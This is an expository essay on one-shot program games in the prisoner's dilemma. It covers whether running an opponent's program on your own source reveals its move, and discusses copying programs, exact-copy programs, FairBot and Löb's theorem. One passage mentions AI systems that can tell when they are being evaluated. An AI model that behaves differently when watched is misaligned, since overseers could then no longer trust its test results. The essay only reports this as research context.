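# When one run of an opponent's program on your own source reveals its move in a one-shot program game

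## Program games and what each program is given

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. A referee gives each program the other's source code, runs both, and determines the players' payoffs from the actions the programs return. Game theorists have studied these games since the 1980s, chiefly because they let two players who meet only once cooperate where ordinary reasoning would lead both not to. Program games can also be taken literally. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher, gives Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations. The charity could publish the system's code, and whoever deals with the charity could act on it.

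In a program game, the opponent's program works as a function whose main input is your own program. If you have the opponent's program, you can run it on yours, and the output may be exactly the move you are about to face. Whether one run is enough to reveal that move depends a good deal on what each program receives.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The actions that the programs return are their moves in an ordinary game, called the base game. Most of this literature uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a version in which two bank robbers sit in separate cells and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges.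 Staying silent is cooperating (C) and confessing is defecting (D).

Points are easier to work with than prison terms. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, where language models write the programs, use what they call the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
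| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting, and all of them hold for these payoffs. First, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Second, defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating may bring 0. Third, defection strictly dominates cooperation, because you get 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Howard thought this last argument the most powerful, and it is hard to disagree. But if both players follow it, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

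The dominance argument rests on the usually unstated premise that the other player's action stays fixed while you vary yours. That seems safe enough for two people in separate cells, but it fails when the players are programs that read each other's source code.

### The program game

Call the two submitted programs p and q. The first player's program returns the action p(q), the second player's returns q(p), and the payoffs are those of the base game for that pair of actions:

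- first player: u₁(p(q), q(p))
- second player: u₂(p(q), q(p))

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition, apart from notation. In the pair (p(q), q(p)), p is the function in the first entry and the argument in the second. A player who swaps p for another program may therefore change both actions, so dominance in the base game no longer decides which program to submit.

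A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs where no player gains by replacing only their own. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the game always admits constant programs, which ignore their input and return a fixed action. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, just as two defecting players were in the original game, but the program game also has other equilibria.

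*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009) proves that it makes no sense to say only that players see each other's strategies, without requiring those strategies to be programs. Suppose a set S contained every possible strategy, each one a rule that assigns an action to every member of S. A new rule could then respond to each member s with the opposite of what s does when it meets itself. This rule differs from each s in its response to s, so S did not contain every strategy. As Wärneryd notes, earlier work avoids this problem by allowing only strategies that someone can write down as a program. A programmer can still write the contrary rule as a program that runs s on s and returns the other action. Given its own source, though, that program would have to return the opposite of its own answer, so it runs forever instead.

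The rules need to cover programs that never return anything. Howard would allow each program a fixed time or number of steps. Duclaux and colleagues restrict the game to a set of programs that all halt on one another.

### The exact-copy program

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea through McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. McAfee's paper was unpublished, and Howard learned of it only when the 1988 article was about to go to press. Howard started from Ken Binmore's suggestion to study games between players who have their Gödel numbers (integers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the concept to Howard, although McAfee's paper came earlier, and credits its further formalisation to Tennenholtz.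 Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium".

Oesterheld told Filan that the early papers all found the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* bases it on von Neumann's remark that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The exact-copy program treats its opponent only as a file. It compares the opponent's text with its own, and the result determines its action.

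With the payoffs above, the equilibrium takes two lines to check. If both players submit the exact-copy program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the remaining exact-copy program defects, so the player who switched gets 1 at most. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five of one that always defects, each playing the other nine once. At 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, every exact-copy program finishes with 17 points and every defector with 9. (Howard's own payoffs were slightly different, and gave 13 and 9.)

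Howard saw the weakness. If one of the two programs has a few extra spaces, they defect against each other, even though the difference is trivial.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz went on to show how much else the same device can hold in place. The result needs two terms. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies in the base game produces it on average, where a strategy may be random and the two players randomise independently. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player makes the best possible reply:

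vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of uᵢ)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest thing your opponent can do is defect. Your best reply is also to defect, so your minimax payoff is 1. Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least their minimax payoff. The theorem is that players can get given payoffs in some program equilibrium exactly when those payoffs are feasible and individually rational.

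Mutual cooperation at (3, 3) passes both tests, but so do some unequal outcomes. If the first player cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y, the first player's average payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy. If the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4. The first player gets less than under mutual cooperation but still more than 1, so some program equilibrium supports this outcome. The pair (0, 5) fails because the player with 0 could guarantee at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, and (5, 5) fails because no pair of strategies yields it.

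The proof extends the exact-copy program. Both players submit the same text, which contains the agreed strategy for each role and the punishment that holds each player to their minimax. The program plays the agreed strategy for its own role if the other player's text is identical to its own, and the punishment otherwise. It looks up its role from an index the language provides. The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds supports a similar range of payoffs. Here one round is enough, because a program can detect a deviation in the other player's source before it acts.

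The exact-copy program compares source text without predicting the opponent's move, so it defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that would have cooperated with it.

### How a program refers to its own source

Both comparing and running require p to have its own text, but so far the referee has passed it only the text of q. And p cannot simply include a complete quoted copy of itself, because that copy would have to include another copy, and so on without end.

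The standard way round this is the technique behind a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Part of the text is stored as data and used twice, once as the instructions and once as the quotation of them. Howard gives an example in English. Its first half is a set of instructions for examining a text, and its second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. Anyone who follows them checks that the text begins with the quoted words and that the rest of it is those words again inside quotation marks, which is true only of the algorithm itself. Howard's appendix does the same in BASIC, with eighteen working lines, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and an END. Logicians get this kind of self-reference from a theorem called the diagonal lemma, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses for CliqueBot, its version of the exact-copy program.

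A simpler approach is for the referee to pass each program its own source. Tennenholtz's small programming language has a built-in term, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the text of whichever program uses it, and Cooper and colleagues assume that programs can always access their own code. But if the referee gives q two inputs, its own source and the source of p, anyone who runs q beforehand must supply the same two. If either is missing or false, the run no longer matches the one in the game.

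Cooper and colleagues also give each program random numbers as input. The notation p(q) omits these, so it describes a program fully only if nothing besides q affects the action.

### Three simple programs

Two of the constant programs have names. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C
```

```
DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

The copying program does use its input. It runs the opponent on the copying program's own source and returns whatever action comes back.

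```
CopyingProgram(opponent):
    action = run opponent on my_source
    return action
```

Howard described a program of this sort in 1988 under the name TAT-FOR-TAT. It runs on a computer fast enough to calculate what a slower program will play against it, and then plays the same move. Against CooperateBot the run returns C, the copying program cooperates, and both players get 3. Against DefectBot the run returns D and both get 1. The same happens against the exact-copy program, because the two programs' texts differ. In each case the copying program gets the opponent's actual move before committing to its own, without analyzing the opponent's code. Against a second copying program, however, each run starts another, and neither program ever returns an action. To avoid this, *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) adds a small chance of cooperating without running the opponent.

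The copying program gets only 3 against CooperateBot, when defecting would have earned 5. In return, it gives other players a reason to cooperate. A player who knows they face it can get 3 by submitting CooperateBot but only 1 by submitting DefectBot. Howard observed that cooperating is also the best choice against the slower programs.

Howard's first thought was that a program could win a tournament of such programs by reading in the opponent's program, simulating it with its own program as data, and then picking the best strategy. The second was that the simulation is wasted effort, because defection has the higher payoff whatever the simulation shows. But a program that runs q and then defects regardless contains that rule in its source, which q receives. If running q is useful, it must be because the run reveals how q responds to p as written. Duclaux and colleagues regard a successful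 simulation as a concrete computational proof of how the simulated program behaves. The question is whether one run of q on p shows p's author which move q will make in the game, or only which move q made in that run.

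## The case that one run is enough

For many programs, the move returned in a test run is always the same as the move played in the game. A closed program is deterministic, and its output depends only on the source code it receives. It uses no random numbers, clock, stored memory or hidden instructions. If q is closed and halts on p, one run of q on p returns the action that q will play against p in the game.

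### Why this is true

A running program passes through a series of states. A state is everything in the program's memory, plus its current position in its instructions. In a deterministic program, each state determines the next.

Whether you or the referee runs q on p, q starts with the same instructions and the same text of p. Because q is closed, nothing else affects either run, so both begin in the same state. If they are in the same state after n steps, they are in the same state after n + 1. They therefore stop at the same step and return the same action.

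Duclaux and colleagues formalised program games in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. They give each run some "fuel", a number that limits how far the evaluation can go. By their definition, a program plays an action if it returns that action with some amount of fuel. That action is unique because the evaluator is deterministic and adding fuel never changes an answer already returned with less. So your computer and the referee's can set different step limits for the opponent's program q and still get the same action, as long as q can finish within both.

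The condition that q halts on p matters. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a rule that assigns a default action, such as defection, to a program that doesn't halt. Under that rule, q has a definite move against p even if it runs forever. But you could never learn that move by running q, because however long you have waited, q may still halt and cooperate.

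If the run ends, any further run would return the same action. You don't need to understand q, which helps if q is long or badly written. If p is closed too, you can run p on q to get your own move, so you know your exact payoff before you submit anything.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner relied on execution in this way when they tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To get the correct answers, they simply ran every strategy against that player. The best of their twelve models, o4-mini, matched the runs on 88% of the strategies. (Some of the strategies make random choices, and the argument above doesn't cover those.)

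### Why this is not ordinary software testing

One run of q on p is enough only because q will receive a single input in the game, and you wrote that input. The run shows nothing about what q does with other inputs. This is consistent with the fact that testing can't show a program to be correct. Someone can test a payroll system on a few thousand inputs, and a user may still type in something nobody had thought of.

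Duclaux and colleagues describe what goes wrong when a program is tested on inputs other than the ones that matter. If you know only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, its author could have made it do anything on the remaining inputs without your noticing. They prove that if both players can make such changes undetected, the pure program equilibria produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

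They conclude that testing can deter bad behaviour only if a program can't tell test inputs from those of the real interaction, and they see the same problem in AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them. When you run q on p, however, the test input and the real input are the same text, so a closed program can't tell them apart.

### A worked example

Let q be a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. It was the sample entry in a 2013 program tournament on the forum LessWrong.

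```
q(opponent):
    action = run opponent on CooperateBot
    if action is C: return C
    otherwise:      return D
```

Duclaux and colleagues call it TitForTatBot, because it repays the opponent for how the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. Let p be the copying program. To get p's move, the referee runs p on q, and this sets off three nested runs:

```
p(q) starts
    q(p) starts
        p(CooperateBot) starts
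            CooperateBot(p) returns C
        p(CooperateBot) returns C
    q(p) returns C
p(q) returns C
```

The copying program p runs q on p to get q's action. That action depends on how p treats CooperateBot, so q runs p on CooperateBot. In this inner run, p runs CooperateBot on p. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, which p copies. Because p cooperated with CooperateBot, q returns C, and the outer run of p copies that too.

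The referee also has to run q on p separately to get q's move. That run repeats the middle part of the trace and ends in C for the same reasons, so both players get 3. The run that p's author made the day before would also end in C.

If q ran p against q, the two would run each other without end, as two copying programs do. The chain ends because q instead runs p against CooperateBot, which starts no runs. For the same reason, q also halts against a copy of itself. In that game, q(q) runs q(CooperateBot), which runs CooperateBot(CooperateBot), and all three return C.

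### Trying out candidates against a known opponent

Suppose you can see q before you submit a program, and q's author can no longer change it. You can write several candidate programs, run q once on each to get q's move, and run each on q to get yours.

Two of the candidates below are new. DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues study, runs its opponent on DefectBot and returns the opposite action. The last candidate compares its opponent's text with CooperateBot's and cooperates if they are identical. Otherwise it defects.

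| Your program | Its move against CooperateBot | q's move against it | Its move against q | Your payoff | Payoff to q's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| Copying program | C | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | D | D | C | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperates only with CooperateBot | C | C | D | 5 | 0 |

The second and third columns are the same because q always copies your program's move against CooperateBot. A program that cooperates only with CooperateBot therefore defects against q while q cooperates. This earns 5, the highest payoff in the game, so you can stop searching once you find such a program.

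A program can also do this without comparing text. Duclaux and colleagues' OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot passes both checks, so OBot cooperates with it. q cooperates with CooperateBot but not with DefectBot, so OBot defects against q while q cooperates with OBot. OBot's use is narrow, though, because two OBots defect against each other.

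You can score a candidate program by running q on it, but you have to come up with the candidates yourself. If you had tried only the first four programs, you would have settled for 3, and nothing in the results would have shown that 5 was available. To come up with the fifth, you more or less have to read q and notice that it never checks how you treat q itself.

*RevengeBench* (2026) puts a program writer in a similar position. A challenger plays repeated rounds against a target whose code stays fixed, and can revise its own code after seeing the results. In one condition the challenger also gets the target's source. The instructions discourage hard-coded tricks that would beat this exact target but fail against a slightly changed one, which makes sense if you want to measure general skill. In a one-shot program game where the opponent's program q is already fixed, you have no such reason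 to avoid these tricks, because you will face the same q that you tested.

### The run must use the source you submit

The proposition is about p exactly as written. If you edit p after the run, you have a new program, and q will receive the new text.

Suppose you run q on CooperateBot, get back C, and try to exploit this by changing the last line to "return D". Your program is now DefectBot, so q defects against it and you get 1 instead of the 5 you hoped for. The result of a run can help you decide whether to submit p, but you can't use it to improve p without running q again.

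Even a small edit can change an opponent's move, as an extra space does with the exact-copy program. Most edits don't change q's move, because it depends only on how p treats CooperateBot. Cooper and colleagues count this as an advantage of programs that run their opponents, which respond the same way to any two programs that act the same. But a single run of q doesn't show that q is such a program, so it's easier to freeze the file, run q on it and submit that file. If a submission form strips out comments or changes the line breaks, the run should use the version that comes out of the form.

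A program that runs its opponent during play, as the copying program does, automatically meets this condition if its copy of its own source is correct, because it gives the opponent the same text its author submitted.

Running the opponent on a stand-in simpler than your real program avoids long chains of nested runs, but the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows how this fails. The post's first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, is the same program as our q. It runs the opponent on CooperateBot, but the opponent's input in the game will be NiceProbeSimulator.

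The post then gives a program that beats NiceProbeSimulator. This second program runs its opponent with nothing in place of the other player's source and returns the resulting action, or D if the run causes an error. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the second program cooperates with it. NiceProbeSimulator crashes because it has no program to run, so the second program defects against it. But NiceProbeSimulator only tests how the second program plays against CooperateBot. That test returns C, so NiceProbeSimulator cooperates and gets 0.

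According to the post, an opponent can detect any test against a naive stand-in, and fixing this particular trick won't help. The trick doesn't work against the copying program, which runs the second program on its own real source, gets D, and defects.

### What the opponent would do if you defected

Running q on p gives you q(p). It doesn't show what q would do if p defected, which you may also want to know.

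This is why the copying program passes up the 5 it could get by defecting against CooperateBot. Its run returns C against both CooperateBot and q, but DefectBot gets only 1 against q. The result of the run therefore doesn't show whether defecting would raise the copying program's payoff or lower it.

The question "what would q do if p defected?" has no single answer, because q responds to the program it faces and not to that program's move. In the table, DefectBot and the program that cooperates only with CooperateBot both defect against q, but q defects against DefectBot and cooperates with the other. Even a cleverer program would therefore have to specify which defecting program takes p's place before the question had a definite answer.

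In Oesterheld and Filan's interview, Filan wanted to ask whether an opponent would cooperate with "a version of me that defects", but couldn't find a way to specify that version. Oesterheld thought the question raises the usual problem with supposing something false. If p is deterministic and cooperates with q, then "p defects against q" is false, and it is unclear what else should change if we suppose it is true. In a repeated game you could defect in round 20 and see what happens, but a one-shot game has no later rounds in which to try this.

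To get around this, Filan suggested finding where in memory the opponent's program stores your output and overwriting it, but called this very hacky and doubted that it was even right. Oesterheld instead suggested restricting the game so that programs can run each other but can't read each other's source. You could then replace every call to your program with a fixed action, and the question would at least be well defined.

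It still wouldn't find the best reply to q. The only call q makes is to run p on CooperateBot. If the result is replaced with D, q defects, so q seems to punish every defector, but the last row of the table shows that it doesn't.

Before you submit, you can find out more reliably how q responds to the defecting program you have in mind by writing that program and running q on it.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

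If you know that you will face CooperateBot, and nobody else will ever run your program, DefectBot is the best choice because it earns you 5. The harder question is whether a program you have to submit before you know the opponent should defect against CooperateBot.

Filan thought it "pretty sad" that a program which copies its opponent's move ends up cooperating with CooperateBot. Oesterheld was less sure. One reason was that somebody who has thought about program games may have submitted CooperateBot as part of a larger scheme. Suppose your opponent chooses at random from a list of programs:

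1. CooperateBot.
2. A program that cooperates only if you cooperate with CooperateBot. This is q.
3. A program that cooperates only if you cooperate with q.

The list continues in the same way, and each program checks how you treat the one before it. With the payoffs used here, defecting against one program gains you at most 2 points when your opponent draws that program. It loses you at least 3 when your opponent draws the next one. So if each program is at least two-thirds as likely as the one before it, defecting against any of them doesn't pay, and that includes CooperateBot. (The list has to be endless, since otherwise you could safely defect against the last program on it.)

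Oesterheld also put this in terms of where your program might be running. In the trace above, q ran p on CooperateBot to decide its own move, even though nobody had submitted CooperateBot. When your program receives CooperateBot's source, it may be playing the real game or running inside a different opponent's program, and it returns the same action either way.

The programs in Duclaux and colleagues show that exploiting a cooperator can lower a program's payoff against other programs. DBot defects against CooperateBot and would get 5 from it. But q defects against DBot because DBot defects against CooperateBot, so DBot gets 0 against q. Two DBots get 1 each.

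EBot is a better-designed exploiter than DBot. It defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates with programs that cooperate with either CooperateBot or the copying program. EBot gets 5 from CooperateBot and still cooperates with a copy of itself, which is roughly what Filan was asking for. Against q it gets 0, as DBot does. No redesign can fix this, because q defects against every program that exploits CooperateBot.

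How much this matters depends on who writes the opposing programs. Oesterheld pointed out that you wouldn't want to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, because nobody put it there to see how you would treat it. Filan thought that people do submit bad programs to real contests, and that you want to take advantage of them. Oesterheld largely agreed about contests, and guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries do nothing useful. If your program could find out who wrote its opponent, it could be more careful with someone who has published on program equilibrium than with a beginner.

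Oesterheld also compared the problem to tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat never exploits an unconditional cooperator either, but people still consider it reasonable.

I think the contest case is the stronger one in practice.

It is much more reasonable to expect a single q from an opponent than an endless, carefully weighted list, because q was the sample entry in a real tournament. With these payoffs, it takes three CooperateBots to make up for two q's.

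### Publishing a copying program first

So far, the player who sees the other's program has had the advantage, but that changes if the program they see is the copying program. Oesterheld explained to Filan that if you submit a copying program first and let the other player respond, the other player has a reason to cooperate.

A closed program that doesn't randomise gets 3 or 1 against the copying program, never 5. Randomising doesn't help. If the second player's program cooperates with probability y, the copying program independently cooperates with the same probability, and the second player's average payoff is 1 + 3y − y², which reaches its maximum of 3 at y = 1.

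Other programs do worse or ask for more when you publish them first:

| Program published first | A best reply | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 0 | 5 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| q | Cooperates only with CooperateBot | 0 | 5 |
| Exact-copy program | The same text | 3 | 3 |
| Copying program | CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |

The copying program cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, while the exact-copy program does as well only if the second player submits identical text. The second player must avoid submitting another copying program, since neither would ever return an action, but this is easy because the first program is already published.

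Economists call this order of play a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to something and the other sees it and responds. Oesterheld's example was an auctioneer who announces the algorithm that will decide who gets a broadcasting frequency. The bidders can study the algorithm, but the auctioneer needn't know anything about them in advance.

Being able to run the other player's program isn't enough to produce cooperation here. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can run the other and learn the other's move. It shows that if running the other player is itself rewarded, the player who can do it always does, and the other player is in effect moving first. It assumes that the player who learns the move then chooses the reply with the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply to cooperation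 is defection, so the other player would expect to be exploited and would defect as well.

The copying program avoids this because it answers cooperation with cooperation, even though defecting would pay more. But it can only persuade the other player if it can't be replaced later. If you publish a copying program, wait for the other player to submit CooperateBot and then switch to DefectBot, you get 5 and they get 0. A second player who suspects you can do this has no reason to cooperate. The referee therefore has to hold the first player to the published text, just as you have to submit the same text you ran q on.

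## The case for comparing, proving or reading instead of running

A player who has seen a published copying program can avoid submitting another one. If both players must submit without seeing the other's program, both may choose the copying program, and then neither program returns an action. Several researchers have therefore preferred programs that don't run their opponents. Such a program can compare the opponent's text with its own, search for a proof of what the opponent will do, or ask a language model to read the code.

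### Two copying programs

Let p and q be copying programs by different authors, so that their texts differ. To get p's move, the referee runs p on q:

```
p(q) starts
    q(p) starts
        p(q) starts
            q(p) starts
                ...
```

The program p runs q on p to get q's action. But q is also a copying program, so it runs p on q, which is the same computation the referee started. Both programs are deterministic, so the inner run of p also starts q on p, and the nesting never ends. Each run needs an action from the run inside it before it can return its own, so none of them returns. On a real computer, the unfinished runs eventually use up the memory. Running q on p the day before doesn't help, because that run never ends either.

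When two programs each copy the other's action, both playing C and both playing D fit their instructions, and the code doesn't determine which occurs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed looking directly for outcomes that fit both programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that there may be several such outcomes, or none. For example, no outcome fits if a copying program meets a program that runs its opponent and returns the opposite action, because the two actions would have to be both the same and different.

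Duclaux and colleagues say they focus on programs that use proofs because of this endless recursion. It happens only if each program's runs lead back to the other. Seven of the eight programs in their main library never cause it when you run them on a copying program. Two are constant, three run their opponent only on constant programs, and two search for proofs. The eighth, EBot, may also run you on a copying program. This is weak evidence about real opponents, because Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt on one another. But it shows that a program can respond to your source in quite elaborate ways without causing endless recursion. A random stopping rule or a time limit can also end the recursion.

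### Comparing the texts first

The easiest repair is to add a comparison to the copying program:

```
ComparingCopier(opponent):
    if opponent is identical to my_source: return C
    action = run opponent on my_source
    return action
```

Two identical copies of this program now cooperate immediately. Comparing always ends because both texts are finite. If q is identical to p and both are closed, comparing also shows, without a run, that the two programs must return the same action, because they get the same input.

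But if one author adds a comment, the texts no longer match, so the programs run each other and keep calling back and forth forever. Testing your program against itself can't rule this out, because each version still halts against an exact copy.

The exact-copy program avoids this by defecting whenever the texts differ, even by a space. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two players also lose mutual cooperation if one writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. You could give your program a list of acceptable texts, but then you have to do all the reasoning about other programs in advance.

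If two players can agree on a file beforehand, few methods work better than comparing source code. Comparing is much less useful against a stranger, whose program may be cooperative but unlike any you have seen.

### An opponent that does the opposite

There is also an argument that no method of prediction can work against everyone. Suppose you have a routine H that takes the source of any two programs, q and p, and predicts what q will do against p. H always halts and returns C or D. Someone who knows H can write this opponent:

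```
Contrarian(opponent):
    prediction = H(my_source, opponent)
    if prediction is C: return D
    otherwise:          return C
```

Contrarian defects against p if H predicts that it will cooperate, and cooperates if H predicts that it will defect, so H is wrong about Contrarian for every p. This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. It applies to every H that always halts.

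Running q on p isn't a routine of this kind, because it doesn't always halt. If H just runs q on p, Contrarian begins by running Contrarian on p, which starts the same run again, so H never returns an answer.

The argument counts against proofs and reading as much as against running. For some opponents, any method must either give a wrong answer or fail to give one. In the prisoner's dilemma, your payoff depends on which mistake the method makes. Suppose p cooperates exactly when H predicts cooperation. If H predicts that Contrarian will cooperate, p cooperates, Contrarian defects, and you get 0. If H predicts defection, p defects, Contrarian cooperates, and you get 5. Nobody has a reason to submit Contrarian against a program that predicts cooperation only when it has proof.

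### Searching for a proof

The Löbian FairBot is a program of this kind:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise:       return D
```

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because every program's text can be encoded as a number. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Unlike the exact-copy program's move, FairBot's move doesn't depend on its opponent's formatting or programming language.

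FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because it can easily prove that CooperateBot always cooperates, and it defects against DefectBot. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the endless chain of copying programs again. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% thought that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

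In fact they cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, which uses the symbol □φ for "there is a proof of φ in PA":

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA doesn't meet this condition for every statement φ, even if everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", for example, it would also prove 0 = 1. For two FairBots, the implication follows from their source code.

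*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. From the source code, □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
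3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). All of this reasoning can be done in PA.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Both searches find what they are looking for, and both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline in words how the theorem's proof escapes the circle, using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then there is also a proof that it has one, and from these two you can prove that both programs cooperate. But a proof of cooperation makes both programs cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This proves Ψ, so Ψ has a proof, and both programs therefore cooperate. The argument doesn't require following one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning,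 level after level.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's.

The forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. It reports that this cuts the length and complexity of the proofs by roughly a factor of three, and it extends the result to groups of programs.

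The copying program also does well against FairBot. A proof that the copying program cooperates with FairBot would make FairBot cooperate, and the copying program would then copy that move. Löb's theorem therefore applies again, so both cooperate and get 3. The copying program's run of FairBot will finish if FairBot's proof search has a limit, because FairBot doesn't run the copying program in turn.

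### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search for ever, since there are infinitely many possible proofs. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, only looks at proofs of at most k characters, so it always halts. Two copies of it need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch supplies. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k:

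> Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), where f(k) grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

For ordinary proof systems, "fast enough" means faster than the logarithm of k. To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. Two copies of FairBotₖ therefore cooperate when k is above the threshold.

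The logarithm appears because one general proof covers every large k, and the proof for a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. A billion, for example, has ten digits. The limit k grows much faster than its number of digits, so the proof fits once k is large enough. Critch also shows that differently written programs with different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program allows longer proofs for longer opponents.

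This doesn't tell you how large k has to be. Critch and colleagues give the example of a proof that DefectBot defects, which won't fit into 10 characters but should certainly fit into a billion, or about 200,000 pages. Finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots is still an open problem, according to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026). Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

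### Whether anyone can find the proofs

Critch and colleagues' programs search for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of length 20. A computer checking a billion strings a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all, and every interesting proof is longer than 20 characters.

Critch and colleagues reply that a program doesn't have to search in this order. If it tries the known proof of mutual cooperation first, the search ends in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary computer using the search methods of existing proof software.

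Recent work makes this more plausible. Duclaux and colleagues used proofs checked by Lean to settle all but two of the 36 pairings in their eight-program library, counting each program against itself. Language models wrote most of the code, which came to about 159,000 lines in two months. One result is that two FairBots cooperate for every large enough k. But people and models found these proofs outside the game, and the programs are only a few lines long. In the game, the programs would have to search for proofs themselves, which Duclaux and colleagues still call computationally impractical.

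Large programs are a more serious difficulty. FairBot defects against a cooperative program if it can't find a proof that the program cooperates, so badly organised code can prevent mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider this good because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check. That may be right if you are choosing rules for a whole population of programs, but it doesn't help you find out what one messy program is about to do, whereas running the program can. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) goes further and calls formal verification of an adversary's program hopeless in practice.

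Some moves have no short proof even when the program is tiny. Duclaux and colleagues' AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that AntiBot defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So AntiBot defects against itself, but no proof of at most k characters shows this. A run would show it once AntiBot's search ended.

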